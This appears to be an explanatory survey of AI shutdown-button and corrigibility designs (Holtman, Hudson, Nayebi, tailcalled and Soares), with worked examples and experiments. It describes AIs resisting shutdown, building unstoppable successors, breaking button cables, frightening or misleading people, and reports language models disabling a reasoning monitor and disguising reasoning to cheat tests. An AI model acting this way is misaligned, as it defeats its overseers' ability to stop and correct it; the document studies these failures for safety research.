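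Holtman also tested whether the agent could be bribed with petrol cars to delete the payment from its own reward function. Without the fine, the agent refused four cars and accepted six. A separate penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raised the number of cars needed to about 5,006. But if such a penalty is too high, the agent may devote a lot of resources to protecting itself against meteorites, and anyone can extort cars from it by threatening to alter its reward function.

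Pressing or disabling the button must also leave the agent worse off. In the simulations, the agent did neither when interference reduced production by 1%, but was willing to do either when interference raised production by 1%. Holtman suggests making the agent depend on regular signed messages from a control centre. If the messages stop, the agent treats that as a button press. To fake them, it would have to crack the encryption or attack the centre.

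The proof that the design works covers a large class of worlds, but it requires, among other conditions, that the agent's best actions always include one that leaves its reward function untouched. *New paper*, a forum post about follow-up work, describes replacing the button with a terminal through which people can send the agent a new reward function. A balancing term keeps the agent's expected future utility the same whatever happens at the terminal.

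### The dispute over unstoppable successors

A commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* asked whether Wentworth knew that Holtman had solved the problem in 2019. After spending about an hour on Holtman's paper, Wentworth replied that the design basically doesn't work. He argued that until the shutdown button is pressed, the compensating term in the agent's utility function cancels every effect of the shutdown goal. The agent therefore acts as if it had only its task goal, which gives it no reason to make its successors stoppable.

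The payment doesn't quite cancel every incentive, because it leaves the agent with a reason to protect its own stop code. Suppose that when the button is pressed, a task agent could have earned 20 more and a stop agent could earn 10. The payment is the difference, 10, so an agent that now pursues the stop goal properly ends up with 10 + 10 = 20. The payment assumes that the stop code works, so it stays at 10 even if the code is damaged and the agent earns −20. The agent's total is then −20 + 10 = −10.

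But suppose the code is fine and the surroundings are so bad that even a working stop agent could score only −20. The compensating reward then rises to 40, and the total is 20 again. A helper the agent has built is part of the surroundings, so if it can't be stopped, the harm it does after the button is pressed doesn't lower the agent's total.

The simulations are consistent with this. Holtman let the agent build a second petrol line, run by a sub-agent, with or without a stop function. With the payment alone, the agent was indifferent between the two. With the fine as well, it built only the stoppable one. The agent sent the stop signal only after the button press, so the second line made ten more petrol cars before it reacted. With no fine and only 90% of the payment, the agent also built the stoppable line, but it went back to lobbying a little.

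The commenter cited these results. Wentworth disagreed, saying that the agent with only the payment would actively prefer the unstoppable sub-agent, and proposed a test in which the agent makes only one choice, at the start. It chooses between a machine that builds a petrol car at every step forever and one that switches to electric cars when someone presses the button.

The answer can be calculated from the definitions in Holtman's paper, which discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. The press again comes after six cars. With the payment alone, the agent's total equals what the machine would earn under the original task rewards. The unstoppable machine earns 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. The other machine earns about 9.4 from its six petrol cars and 5.3 from the electric cars that follow, for a total of 14.7. The agent therefore chooses the unstoppable machine, as Wentworth predicted.

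In Holtman's simulation, the main agent was indifferent to whether its sub-agent had a stop function because the sub-agent stopped on a signal from the main agent. The main agent's compensating reward depends on an imagined future in which it keeps pursuing the task and never sends that signal, so a stop function does not reduce that reward. Wentworth's machine is connected directly to the button, which is also pressed in the imagined future, so a stop function would halt the machine there and reduce the reward.

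Adding the fine reverses the choice. The unstoppable machine leaves a stop agent with −20, so the agent incurs the fine in every step forever, for a discounted total of 100,000. With the other machine, it incurs the fine only in the early steps, when too many petrol cars are still to come, and the total is about 41,000. Wentworth expected, with less confidence, that his objection would also cover this agent, but by his own test it doesn't.

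However, the fine applies only if a stop agent could no longer earn 5, so it can miss an unstoppable helper that is too small to prevent that. Suppose the main line can build ten electric cars a step and an unstoppable helper builds four petrol cars. A stop agent then earns 10 − 8 = 2 a step, or 20 in total if the factory runs for ever. No fine applies, and the agent prefers this helper to one connected to the button. Raising the threshold would extend the fine to smaller helpers, but if the threshold were higher than anything a stop agent could earn, every plan would be fined equally.

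Wentworth also complained that the paper adds a new patch for each new failure and assumes that the agent can observe everything. The commenter agreed that the corrections with fixed constants weren't very satisfying, but found the proofs intuitive and thought starting again from the 2015 paper would be wasteful.

Holtman also acknowledges that neither correction gives the agent a reason to make a sub-agent stoppable if it builds only petrol engines, because the reward after the press counts only complete cars. Holtman assumes that advanced agents will usually want to keep control of their helpers anyway, since they can't be sure which sub-goals they will need later. But an agent with that control would still have no reason to stop the engine builder after a press, because the reward doesn't count engines.

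One suggestion is to penalise the agent for any sub-agent that can't be stopped, but this requires a definition of "sub-agent" with few loopholes. Holtman gives the example of a hobby club that the agent founds and subsidises, where people have fun building engines for the agent's cars. After someone presses the stop button, the agent would probably end the subsidy, but it is unclear whether it may close the club, or has to stop the members from starting another with their own money. Holtman suggests using the idea of property rights to define stopping as reducing motion and energy use in the parts of the world that the agent owns. Under that rule, a new club that the members paid for themselves could go on building engines.

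## Ignoring the prospect of shutdown, or ranking obedience above the task

The two-branch utility requires the AI to tell whether people want to stop it, and the two-subagent design requires somebody to write down a good stop goal. Two later designs have neither requirement. Rubi Hudson's design lets the AI refuse shutdown and rewards it as though it had refused, whether or not it did. Aran Nayebi's design makes waiting for human permission worth more to the AI than anything it could gain from the task.

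### A request that the AI can refuse

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes an AI on a grid that has to reach a target tile. Its path crosses a tile that may send it a shutdown request, and a button off the path disables these requests. An ordinary AI heads straight for the target and ignores any request. If the designer makes ignoring requests impossible, the AI goes to the button first. If the designer gives it a large reward for shutting down, it keeps stepping back onto the request tile until a request arrives. Forbidding the AI to ignore requests or use the button would work here, but in a larger world nobody can list every way of blocking a request.

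Hudson therefore lets the AI refuse requests without penalty. *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, an earlier forum version of the work, compares this to replacing a "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button. An AI with this option won't sacrifice anything to avoid requests in some other way, so refusal is the only problem left for the designer.

Each action now has two parts: a base action a, such as a step to the left, and a choice to refuse (a₀) or accept (a₁) any request that arrives meanwhile. Let Q(s, a₀) be the total discounted reward that the original goal would yield if the AI took the base action in state s, refused any request, and went on pursuing the original goal. The AI's new reward is

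- Q(s, a₀) if it refuses, and
- Q(s, a₀) + δ if it accepts,

where δ is a positive bonus. The AI maximises only the reward for its current action. It still acts with the future in mind, because Q counts later rewards, but being shut down afterwards costs it nothing.

In Hudson's experiments the target is worth 32, each step of delay takes off 5%, and the tile sends a request 90% of the time. Suppose the direct route takes ten steps and the detour to the button adds four. With a bonus of 8, and with each route treated as a single action, the values are:

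| Action | Value under the original goal | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go direct, refuse | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Go direct, accept | 1.9 | 27.2 |
| Push the button first, refuse | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Push the button first, accept | 15.6 | 23.6 |

The AI still takes the direct route, but it now accepts the request instead of refusing it. The bonus is the same on both routes, so it doesn't make the detour more attractive. The AI also gets the bonus whether or not a request arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

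Managing the news doesn't work here either. Refusing is something the AI does, so assuming a refusal doesn't select the lucky cases. In the earlier coin example, Q is 5 with or without the mechanical arm. Because the AI really can refuse, its designers can check its predictions about refusal against what happens.

### What the guarantee assumes

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the AI's best actions would stay the same in a world where requests sent through designated channels had no effect. A transformed goal passes this test almost by definition, since its reward is already calculated as if requests will be refused. Hudson also proves that until the first request arrives, an AI with the transformed goal does as well on the original goal as an AI that has the original goal, and that no other corrigible goal does better.

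The original goal must concern only the outside world, because the transformation wouldn't remove any value it placed on the AI keeping that goal. The same action must also cause the same outcomes whatever the AI's goal is. That condition fails if people find out an AI's goal and treat the AI differently because of it, although Hudson expects people to be more willing to cooperate with an AI that accepts updates.

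The AI must also choose its actions based on what they cause. A commenter on the forum version objected that language models can follow other decision theories, and that training adjusts a whole policy rather than single decisions. Hudson replied that training will probably favour causal reasoning and that developers could train for it directly if it doesn't, but worried that this wouldn't be robust.

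An AI is indifferent to blocking requests if doing so leaves it no worse off, so Hudson advises developers to ensure that disrupting the channel leaves the AI at least slightly worse off. But blocking can also benefit the AI. Suppose the shortest route to the target runs over the cable from the shutdown button and breaks it, while going round takes one more step. The AI breaks the cable, because Q is calculated on the assumption that the AI would have refused anyway. Hudson acknowledges that an AI may prevent shutdown as a side effect, and suggests adding incentives for cautious behaviour.

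The crane problem of 2015 comes back for the same reason. Software that ignores the stop button is worth 1,000 + δ to the transformed AI, and software that obeys it is worth 999 + δ. The AI won't give up any reward to repair a button or report a fault. So human decisions determine whether the AI shuts down once a request gets through, and the AI gains nothing by trying to influence those decisions, but it doesn't help the request get through.

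A transformed AI also keeps its ordinary reasons to resist shutdown through any channel the designer hasn't designated. Hudson intends this, because an AI that gave way to everybody would be easy to hijack. But the AI would also fully resist a backstop such as being dismantled, unless the designer had listed it. *Defining corrigible and useful goals* recommends a wide network of signals: several buttons, code phrases, a time limit, and a dead man's switch that triggers shutdown if anything disrupts the other channels. With that switch, breaking the cable would count as a request, and the AI would stop. The AI still wouldn't protect the channels from an intruder, since Q is based on the assumption that it would refuse the intruder's request as well.

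The AI receives its reward after it chooses an action and before it carries the action out. Hudson proves that this removes any incentive for the AI to rewrite its own goal for a higher reward, since the rewrite would come too late to affect it. The timing also makes the AI willing to let people stop an action halfway, whereas an AI whose reward depended on how the action turned out would generally care whether it was interrupted. Hudson proves that an AI with a rich enough choice of actions will allow interruptions only if its reward does not depend on how those actions turn out.

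### Successors of a transformed AI

Nothing so far stops the AI from building a helper that refuses every request, which is worth more to the original goal than one that people can shut down. Hudson's extension gives the AI the power to refuse requests on behalf of all its descendants, and then rewards it as though it had used that power. This makes a stoppable helper worth as much as an unstoppable one. A stoppable helper may still take more resources to build, so the extension also penalizes the AI for creating any agent without a goal of the same kind. The penalty has to exceed the whole range of Q, so if Q runs from 0 to 1,000, a penalty of 1,001 is enough.

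This closes the delegation gap only for helpers that the designer's definition covers. Hudson doesn't fully define creating an agent, but suggests that for now it could mean training a neural network on a goal that isn't corrigible. Too broad a definition would prevent some useful actions, and too narrow a definition would allow helpers that can't be stopped. The veto also needs a physical mechanism, because an update to any helper would require the approval of every predecessor still running.

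The forum version suggests that corrigibility might not need to cover successors. On that view, a separate safeguard should prevent an AI from building an unstoppable AI, along with other irreversible acts such as starting a nuclear war or releasing a bioweapon.

### Experiments with the transformation

Hudson's first experiment uses a grid with two shutdown tiles on the way to the target. One sends shutdown requests through a designated channel, and the other shuts the AI down through an undesignated one. Each tile triggers with 90% probability and has its own disabling button. The AI should disable only the undesignated tile. Hudson trained small neural networks in five ways, 64 times each. The table shows their behaviour when both tiles start active, except in the last column, where only the undesignated tile does.

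| Training | Accepted shutdown | Disabled designated requests | Reached the target when no designated request could come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.3% | 10.9% | 98.4% |
| Reward of 2 for shutting down | 6.3% | 10.9% | 96.9% |
| Reward of 128 for shutting down | 9.4% | 10.9% | 98.4% |
| Unable to refuse | 0% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Transformed | 89.1% | 3.1% | 100% |

Since requests arrive only 90% of the time, 89.1% is close to the maximum. The networks that couldn't refuse usually went to the button, as the theory predicts.

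In the row with the reward of 128, however, the networks accepted shutdown in fewer than one run in ten, even though shutting down earned four times as much reward as the target. They had first trained on 512 episodes in which they refused every request, and the 1,024 episodes that followed were evidently too few to change this behaviour. The networks trained on the transformed reward received their bonus on every accepting move, so they had far more chances to learn. The result is good evidence that networks learn the transformed reward quickly, but weaker evidence about the other rewards, because the networks hadn't learned the behaviour those rewards favoured.

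The second experiment used longer training (16,384 episodes). An AI collects ripe and unripe fruit, each worth 1. If it picks an unripe fruit that somebody is supervising, it will probably receive an update that makes it collect only ripe fruit. With fruit on 60% of the tiles, the transformed AI accepted an update in 97.7% of tests, compared with 5.1% for the standard AI. The AI that couldn't refuse updates learned to avoid supervised fruit, picking an average of 0.33, compared with 7.8 for the standard AI. A large reward for updates worked almost as well as the transformation, with 96.4% acceptance. But with fruit on 20% of the tiles, acceptance fell to 74.4% with the reward and was still 95.0% with the transformation.

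Hudson also tested three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, on 64 programming tasks whose tests a program could pass only by cheating. In the prompt, Hudson told them to cheat, but warned that another language model would monitor their reasoning and that their code wouldn't run if the monitor caught them planning to cheat. The tested models could switch off the monitor by writing one line to a settings file.

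When Hudson told the models to pass the tests without getting caught, they disabled the monitor in 73.4% of tasks on average. GLM disabled it every time, while GPT-OSS, which often refused, disabled it in about a third of tasks. With a prompt that described the transformed goal, the average fell to 1.0%. The share of cheating attempts in which the model tried to disguise its reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%.

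But that prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling the monitor". The drop in disabling therefore shows that they followed a direct order. The drop in disguised reasoning is more interesting, because the prompt gave no order about disguise and still mentioned that it could help. However, the prompt no longer included the instruction to avoid getting caught. Hudson suggests training a model on the transformed reward as a further experiment.

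### The off-switch game

Nayebi starts from the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot considering an action can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

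Suppose the action is worth 100 to the human with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 20 on average. If the human always chooses correctly, knowing which case it is, waiting is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60, so the robot waits. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 60 − 100e, and the robot bypasses the human once e exceeds 0.4.

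If the robot is certain that the action is worth 100, and e is the chance that the human mistakenly stops it, waiting is worth 100 − 100e, so any chance of a mistake makes the robot disable the switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves more generally that a robot with no uncertainty will disable its switch if the human is imperfectly rational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) represents the human's irrationality as a random utility function, which allows a full analysis of how such mistakes affect the robot's choice.

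*Defining corrigible and useful goals* objects that the game skips most of the alignment problem, since the robot already wants what is best for the human, whereas a shutdown button has to work on an AI that doesn't want this.

### Five ranked terms

Nayebi keeps the three moves but gives the AI a different reason to wait. In this version neither side may know the full state of the world, and the AI can send messages. Its score has five terms:

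- U₁, deference: +1 if the AI waits for an answer, −1 if it acts without asking or switches itself off.
- U₂, access to the switch: minus the amount by which the AI's move changes the chance that the switch works, compared with doing nothing.
- U₃, truthfulness: +1 if all its messages are true given the state of the world and what it has observed, −1 otherwise.
- U₄, low impact: between −1 and 0. The AI's move changes each of several auxiliary scores by some amount, up or down, compared with doing nothing, and U₄ is minus the average size of those changes.
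- U₅, the task: between −B and B.

The AI maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, where the weights get smaller from α₁ to α₅ and meet three conditions:

1. α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
2. α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
3. α₄ > (2B/c)·α₅

Here c is the size of the smallest nonzero impact penalty. The aim is a ranking like alphabetical order, where a later letter matters only if the earlier ones are the same.

In this example, the task score runs from −10 to 10, with α₅ = 1 and c = 0.5. If deference and the task were the only terms, waiting would score at least α₁ − 10 and acting at most −α₁ + 10, so any α₁ above 10 would make waiting score higher. With the other terms included, α₄ must exceed 20/0.5 = 40, so we use 41. We can then set α₃ = 42 and α₂ = 43. This means α₁ must exceed 42 + 20.5 + 10 = 72.5, so we use 73. The table compares the worst case of waiting with the best case of acting without permission.

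| Term | Weight | Waiting at its worst | Acting at its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | 73 | 73 | −73 |
| Truthfulness | 42 | −42 | 42 |
| Low impact | 41 | −41 | 0 |
| Task | 1 | −10 | 10 |
| Total | | −20 | −21 |

Waiting scores only one unit higher. If α₁ were 72, the totals would be −21 and −20, and the AI would act. The gap between the weights has to grow with the task score. If B is 1,000, the same calculation puts α₁ above 7,000. If the task score has no limit, no finite weight is enough.

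(The table leaves out U₂ because the condition on α₁ has no term for it. The condition is sufficient only if waiting doesn't harm the switch much more than acting would. To cover the worst case there too, α₁ would need another ½α₂, which brings it above 94.)

### The single-round theorem

Nayebi proves that under these conditions an agent following the best policy always waits, doesn't change the chance that the switch works, tells the truth, has no measurable impact, and otherwise does the task as well as it can. The human doesn't have to be rational, because the reward for waiting doesn't depend on the human's answer. This improves on the original game, where a human who is irrational enough loses control.

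However, some of the proof's strength comes from the game's rules. If the AI waits and the human answers "off", the game switches the AI off, so the AI can't ask for permission and then ignore the answer.

The terms also have drawbacks. The AI asks before every action, so somebody has to answer every time. With these weights, the smallest impact that counts carries a penalty of 20.5 units, more than the 20-unit gap between the best and worst task results. If putting up a building changes the auxiliary scores enough to count, the AI won't propose it. U₂ also penalises any change to the switch, including an improvement. Raising the chance that a faulty button works from 50% to 100% carries a penalty of 0.5 × 43 = 21.5 units, so the AI leaves it faulty.

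In this game, the human's answer determines whether the AI shuts down, but the AI can still gain by influencing that answer. U₅ is higher when the human approves an action that looks good. Suppose approval is worth 10 and refusal 0, and a careful choice of true facts raises the chance of approval from 60% to 90%. The AI's expected utility then rises by 3, and it loses nothing on truthfulness.

Nayebi replies that the low-impact term blocks true but misleading statements when they lead towards irreversible outcomes. That leaves misleading statements that lead towards reversible outcomes. One of the suggested auxiliary scores tracks whether, in the most favourable case, anything in the environment could switch the AI off. If the AI talked someone out of using the switch, that person could still use it, so the score wouldn't change.

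### Learning errors and many rounds

An AI will have to learn these terms, and it won't learn them perfectly. Nayebi's second theorem bounds the probability that the AI acts without permission, switches itself off, lies or has a measurable impact. The bound is

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)·ε,

where each Δ is twice the margin by which the weights meet a condition (for the third, c times the margin). The error ε is the planner's shortfall plus four times the largest error in the learned score. In the example Δ₁ is 1, Δ₂ is 23 and Δ₃ is 0.5, so the bound is about 3ε. If the learned score is never wrong by more than 0.1 and planning is perfect, ε is 0.4 and the bound is above 1, which guarantees nothing. Raising the first four weights to 150, 83, 82 and 80 brings it down to 3.7%.

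Larger weights help only if the error doesn't grow with them, but doubling the weight on the deference term also doubles the effect of any mistake in it. The error must also be small in every possible situation. Training usually controls the average error, and an AI with a low average error can still be badly wrong in the rare situation where somebody needs to stop it.

The theorem for many rounds adds a discount factor, γ, by which the AI multiplies the value of a result for each round of delay. Let M be α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅, the maximum score for one round. The proof requires each Δ to be larger than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), so that no future gain can make up for disobeying now. But however the designer chooses the weights, their ordering keeps the smallest Δ below M/5, so γ must be below 1/11. An AI that meets this condition values a result two rounds away at less than 1% of an immediate one, which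 is hardly enough foresight for a long task such as planning a building.

The bound on failure also grows by a factor of 1/γ (more than 11) with each round, so the bound for six rounds is at least 177,000 times the bound for one. An AI with more foresight might still behave well, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

Nayebi also tracks a gradual loss of control with a meter that runs from 0 to 1. If no failure occurs, the probability that the meter passes λ within T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). For λ = 0.9 and ten rounds, this bound is 96%. The guarantee that people end up better off holds only if the worst expected task score in any round is at least B, the highest possible score, and the permitted error is then zero.

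Nayebi assumes that every agent the AI creates inherits the five terms and their weights unchanged. The AI has some reason to keep its own values, since one of the auxiliary scores can penalise changes to them. Nayebi proves that if an attacker overwrites the values, no general procedure can decide whether the altered agent will ever break the rules. Such a procedure could also decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which is the halting problem and is known to be unsolvable.

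### What the AI must know about people

To use the two-branch utility, an AI needs a model of the world with a variable for whether a human wants to stop it, and it has to predict how people who want to stop it would behave. Hudson's AI only has to recognise a signal on a designated channel. It may need to understand people to do its task, but nobody has to locate a variable for their wishes in its model.

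The two-branch utility has the advantage of giving the AI a reason to keep people able to express their wishes. In the earlier example, an AI that killed everyone who could press its button lost 0.95k. Hudson's AI plans as though it would refuse their requests anyway, so it loses nothing by killing them unless its original goal penalizes the killing.

Nayebi's AI doesn't have to guess what people want either, since it asks. But it has to understand its own messages well enough for each to be true or false. It also has to forecast what people would do if it did nothing, because its penalties depend on that forecast. If the operators were about to lock the switch away for the night, the penalties would be measured against a locked switch, and the AI would lose points for keeping it unlocked.

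## Training a system to treat human decisions as beyond its influence

The two-branch utility is a way to score an AI, but it is only useful if a system acts on the score. *Stop button* sketches a way to train such a system with deep learning, which adjusts a large neural network in small steps until it performs well. tailcalled calls the sketch a guess because nobody knows how a highly capable AI would work.

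### Simulated people with fixed wishes

The AI would learn a world model, which predicts how the world changes over time, and a policy, which it would practise in simulations run on that model. The world model would have separate parts for physics and for people, which would interact only through people's bodies. The physics part would pass on what a person can see and hear, and the person part would send back movements, which would act as forces on the body. To fix the human wish W, the trainer would replace the person part and leave the physics part unchanged.

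Each round of training then has three steps:

1. Choose a situation, such as an AI running a building site.
2. Simulate it with people who will try to stop the AI, and adjust the policy slightly to raise B.
3. Simulate it again with people who will never try, and adjust the policy slightly to raise V.

If the stop branch has a weight of k, the adjustment in step 2 counts k times as much. Sometimes the trainer would start a run with people who are content and, partway through, replace them with people who want to stop the AI. Otherwise the AI might be able to tell from the beginning which kind of run it was in.

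This should remove the motive for manipulation, because training reinforces only behavior that raises the score, and frightening people doesn't raise it in either kind of run.

For a simple grid world, tailcalled suggests modelling the human as a maximiser of some reward who also makes many random moves, so that real behaviour doesn't immediately refute the model. The trainer then gives this simulated human a reward or a penalty for pressing the button. A model of the real world is much harder to split into parts. tailcalled isn't sure how to do it, but recommends looking for ideas in neural radiance fields, a technique for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from photographs. Simulating runs to the end would often take too much computation, so the trainer would partly rely on estimates of later scores. tailcalled also hopes that deep learning will make the AI focus less narrowly on its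 button, because trained networks tend to produce good results rather than the best possible ones unless someone optimises them very hard.

The method scores whole policies, so the AI can infer from what it sees that it is probably in the continue branch and then neglect the button. tailcalled considered scoring each action instead. The AI would then always prepare for both possibilities, even after years without an attempt to stop it. But one version, which rewards the AI at every moment for being ready to stop if people want it to, tends to make it ignore past attempts, so it has no reason to stay off if someone tried to stop it yesterday but nobody is trying now.

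*Stop button* reports no experiments. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent language models trained in other ways and found that they accepted nearly all authorised shutdown requests, but that none complied in every scenario.

### When the AI has caused the alarm

Nate Soares questioned the proposal at length in the comments. In his first example, the AI's prospects get worse and it expects less from V than it would get for shutting down, so it considers frightening people into pressing the button. Soares took the proposal to rule this out because only an intervention on people's wishes counts, so the AI gains nothing from a wish it has caused.

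On Tuesday the AI is building a machine to kill everyone, because V happens to reward that. People notice and run for the button. By the reasoning it used on Monday, the AI can lock the doors, since people's wish to stop it has an ordinary cause. Soares couldn't see how the AI could treat people's alarm as a reason to stop on Tuesday without also having a reason to cause that alarm on Monday.

tailcalled answered by following the policy through training. The lock also keeps people out in the runs where they are going to try to stop the AI, so training discourages it. The policy can avoid this loss by never building the lock, or by leaving the door open whenever people want to stop the AI, and either would be safe.

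The dangerous alternative is a policy that locks the door only when people have an ordinary reason for alarm. In the training runs, the simulated AI also builds its killing machine, and the trainer then swaps in people who want to stop it. Their attempts look just like those of people alarmed by the machine, so a policy that ignored such attempts would lose B. This resolves the problem in the story about Tuesday, as long as the simulations include many attempts that follow a real provocation.

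### Frightening people to learn the branch

An AI that doesn't know which branch it is in benefits from finding out early. It can then shut down and get its score if it is in the stop branch, or work on the task without using resources on the button if it is in the continue branch. Soares therefore described a policy in which the AI frightens everyone on the first morning and watches whether they try to press the button. He expected this policy to do better in training than one that prepared for both possibilities for most of the run.

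Whether the trick works depends on how the trainer controls the simulated people. Soares imagined a coin toss at dawn that decides whether people will stop the AI that day. People behave naturally, and the trainer steps in only when they would go against the coin. The AI can then learn something by frightening them. Frightened people naturally run for the button, so if they don't, the trainer must be holding them back.

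tailcalled replied that the trainer controls people's wishes from the start of the run to the end. Contented people stay contented however alarming the AI is, and the others make their attempt at a time that has nothing to do with its behaviour. If frightening people costs 1 unit of V, the AI loses the unit and learns nothing. The wording of *Stop button* was partly to blame for the confusion, because it said that a run might begin with the original model of people, who do react. tailcalled corrected this to the model of people who never want to stop the AI.

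Soares's deeper objection was that trained systems acquire general habits and apply them where training never rewarded them. His example was contraception. Evolution favoured inventiveness and a desire for sex, among other things, and people later combined these to invent condoms, which evolution hadn't selected them to do. In the same way, an AI that has learned to investigate anything puzzling because this helps it run factories might also investigate why people behave so oddly around its button, for instance by frightening them as an experiment.

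tailcalled thought this wouldn't happen, because the training data contain no sign that the AI can affect whether people want to stop it, and so it would never think of fright as a test. But an AI that understood cause and effect everywhere else could notice the exception and look for a hidden explanation. The training gives no direct reward for frightening people, as tailcalled claimed, but that doesn't guarantee that the trained AI won't do it.

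### A coin that nobody has tossed yet

Soares asked for a description of what the finished AI is supposed to believe and aim for, setting aside how it is trained. He suggested that if people's wishes can change partway through a run, the AI should believe that two coins are tossed. The first toss, at the beginning, fixes how people behave at first, and the second, at an unknown later time, fixes how they behave from then on. Only the second toss decides whether the AI's score is B or V.

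Suppose the AI gives the later toss a half-life of one year, meaning a 50% chance of having happened after one year and 75% after two. After t years the chance is 1 − 2^(−t), which is about 0.6% after three days. After twenty years, the chance that the toss has not happened is about one in a million.

If someone reaches for the button on the third day, their wish to press it almost certainly comes from the toss that doesn't matter, so the AI's estimate that it will end up in the stop branch rises only from 50% to 50.3%. Let the finished task and a proper shutdown each be worth 1,000.

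| When someone tries to stop the AI | Score for shutting down | Score for resisting and waiting |
|---|---|---|
| After three days | 503 | 994 |
| After twenty years | nearly 1,000 | nearly 0 |

The AI resists on the third day because it expects to learn later which score applies, and can then shut down or finish the task accordingly. Resisting early and obeying after twenty years is a bad order for a safety device, since people are likely to need the button most while the system is new.

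It doesn't help to drop the first toss and let people behave naturally until the second, because the AI could tell that the second toss had happened when people stopped reacting to what it did. Soares expected such an AI to keep some people around to test, check regularly whether it could still affect their wishes, and defend itself against shutdown until it could no longer affect them.

tailcalled's repair was the definition given earlier, under which a single attempt at any time belongs to the stop branch. An attempt on the third day then proves that the AI is in the stop branch. Shutting down is worth 1,000 and waiting is worth nothing.

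Soares thought that a similar argument would still work. Suppose one toss at the start decides the branch, and in the stop branch a few more tosses, about a year apart, switch people's wish to stop the AI on and off. The AI still gains by learning the result of the first toss early. If people are free to react naturally whenever their reaction agrees with the latest toss, frightening them makes a wish to stop the AI appear sooner.

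tailcalled answered that frightened people might hide their wish until they could act on it safely. A better way to find out is to make the button easy to reach, because anyone who wants to press it will then do so. But tailcalled allowed that a subtler trick might work. The AI could stay friendly while pretending that the button will soon be out of reach, so that anyone who wants to press it hurries. This would work only once, but it shows a gap in the design. Fixing whether people want to stop the AI leaves it free to influence how quickly they act.

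### People who react

Soares's remaining objection is about what happens when the AI leaves training. In every simulation, the AI's actions don't affect whether people want to stop it, but in the real world they do. Soares expected a capable AI to notice that no intervention was holding people's wishes fixed and to conclude that it was in the real world, where its score might not even be defined. It might then prepare for the interventions to resume and prevent people from stopping it in the meantime, or it might pursue whatever fragments of a goal training had left it with.

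The real world is then out of distribution, meaning it differs recognisably from the circumstances the system was trained in. tailcalled at first asked how Soares was measuring this, since simulated people could by chance do exactly what real people would do. A real history therefore needn't be especially improbable by the standards of the training runs.

After a day's thought, tailcalled gave up this defence because of an example about a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In thirty tosses, the most likely single sequence is thirty heads, with a probability of about two in ten million. Someone who estimates the coin's bias from the share of heads will do reasonably well on most sequences but very badly on this one, where they will conclude that the coin never lands tails. Similarly, a policy can do well in almost all training runs and fail on a history that is no less probable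 than the others.

They continued to disagree about how a trained network would model people. tailcalled thought that it could learn a general theory of human behaviour plus an exception for attempts to stop the AI, since large networks have plenty of room for exceptions. Soares replied that an intelligent system would find the exception astonishing, because everything else it had observed would obey physics while some strange force seemed to act on human brains. He was suspicious of any safety scheme that works only if a capable AI never discovers a true fact, and thought that a designer who relies on this should say so prominently.

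tailcalled knew of no proof that intelligence requires this kind of curiosity, and pointed out that most people live comfortably with odd exceptions. Nor does the proposal try to fool an AI about the world it was trained in, because the exception really holds there. Such an AI would simply be worse at understanding this aspect of the real world. tailcalled did admit that an AI that goes on learning about individual people while in use would be more likely to notice the difference.

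Soares also described a simple habit that would be enough to undo the training. When something stable changes just after an AI acts, the AI could sensibly suspect that its action caused the change. An AI with this habit would come to believe, correctly, that it can influence whether people want to stop it. If it also thinks that its score depends on what they want, it has a reason to manipulate them whenever one wish would give it a higher score than the other, like the ordinary maximiser that the design was supposed to replace.

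### Where Soares and tailcalled ended up

Soares eventually restated the proposal in a form that he couldn't immediately break. In this version, the AI is certain that its behaviour can't affect how people's wish to stop it rises and falls over time. If the wish ever passes a fixed threshold, the AI's score is B, and otherwise it is V.

People's wish to stop the AI needs a fair chance of never passing the threshold. Soares first described the wish as the result of endless coin tosses, and tailcalled objected that people would then be almost certain to want to stop the AI eventually. Even a 1% chance each day makes an attempt to stop it within a year about 97% likely. An AI that believed this would press its own button at once.

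Soares conceded that an AI with the restated belief sees no reason to deceive people about whether its goals conflict with theirs. He thought the proposal had the core of a good idea, but it did little to raise his hopes for a satisfying solution. He still rejected the claim that training on altered models of people would produce this belief. He was also uneasy about an AI acting on a false belief, because it would make bad bets on whether people will want to stop it once it becomes frightening. tailcalled added that someone might use such a bet to get the AI to do something very unsafe, because the AI wouldn't expect its behaviour to make shutdown more likely.

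tailcalled replied that the falsehood isn't an arbitrary one. The training procedure selects it because policies that act on it do well by the two-branch utility, so people can judge the result by that utility and by the facts, whatever the policy itself believes. This assumes that the utility is the right one and that the policy still does well by it outside training. Soares had disputed the second assumption throughout.

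After discussing the idea with a colleague, Soares concluded that it was essentially equivalent to a simpler design already known at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked. He wasn't sure that anyone had published it. In both designs the AI believes in a hidden variable, outside the physical world, that determines whether it ought to shut down and that it can't influence. The designs differ in what the AI believes about the button:

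- In MIRI's design, the AI doesn't believe that the button is evidence about the hidden variable. When someone presses the button, the AI starts acting as though the variable says "stop" anyway.
- In tailcalled's design, the AI believes that the button is evidence about the variable, but doesn't believe that its own actions can affect the button. (More exactly, it doesn't believe that they can affect people's wish to press it.)

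tailcalled's AI therefore has a reason to keep the button working, because the button tells it which score applies. MIRI's AI learns nothing from the button, so it has no such reason to look after it.

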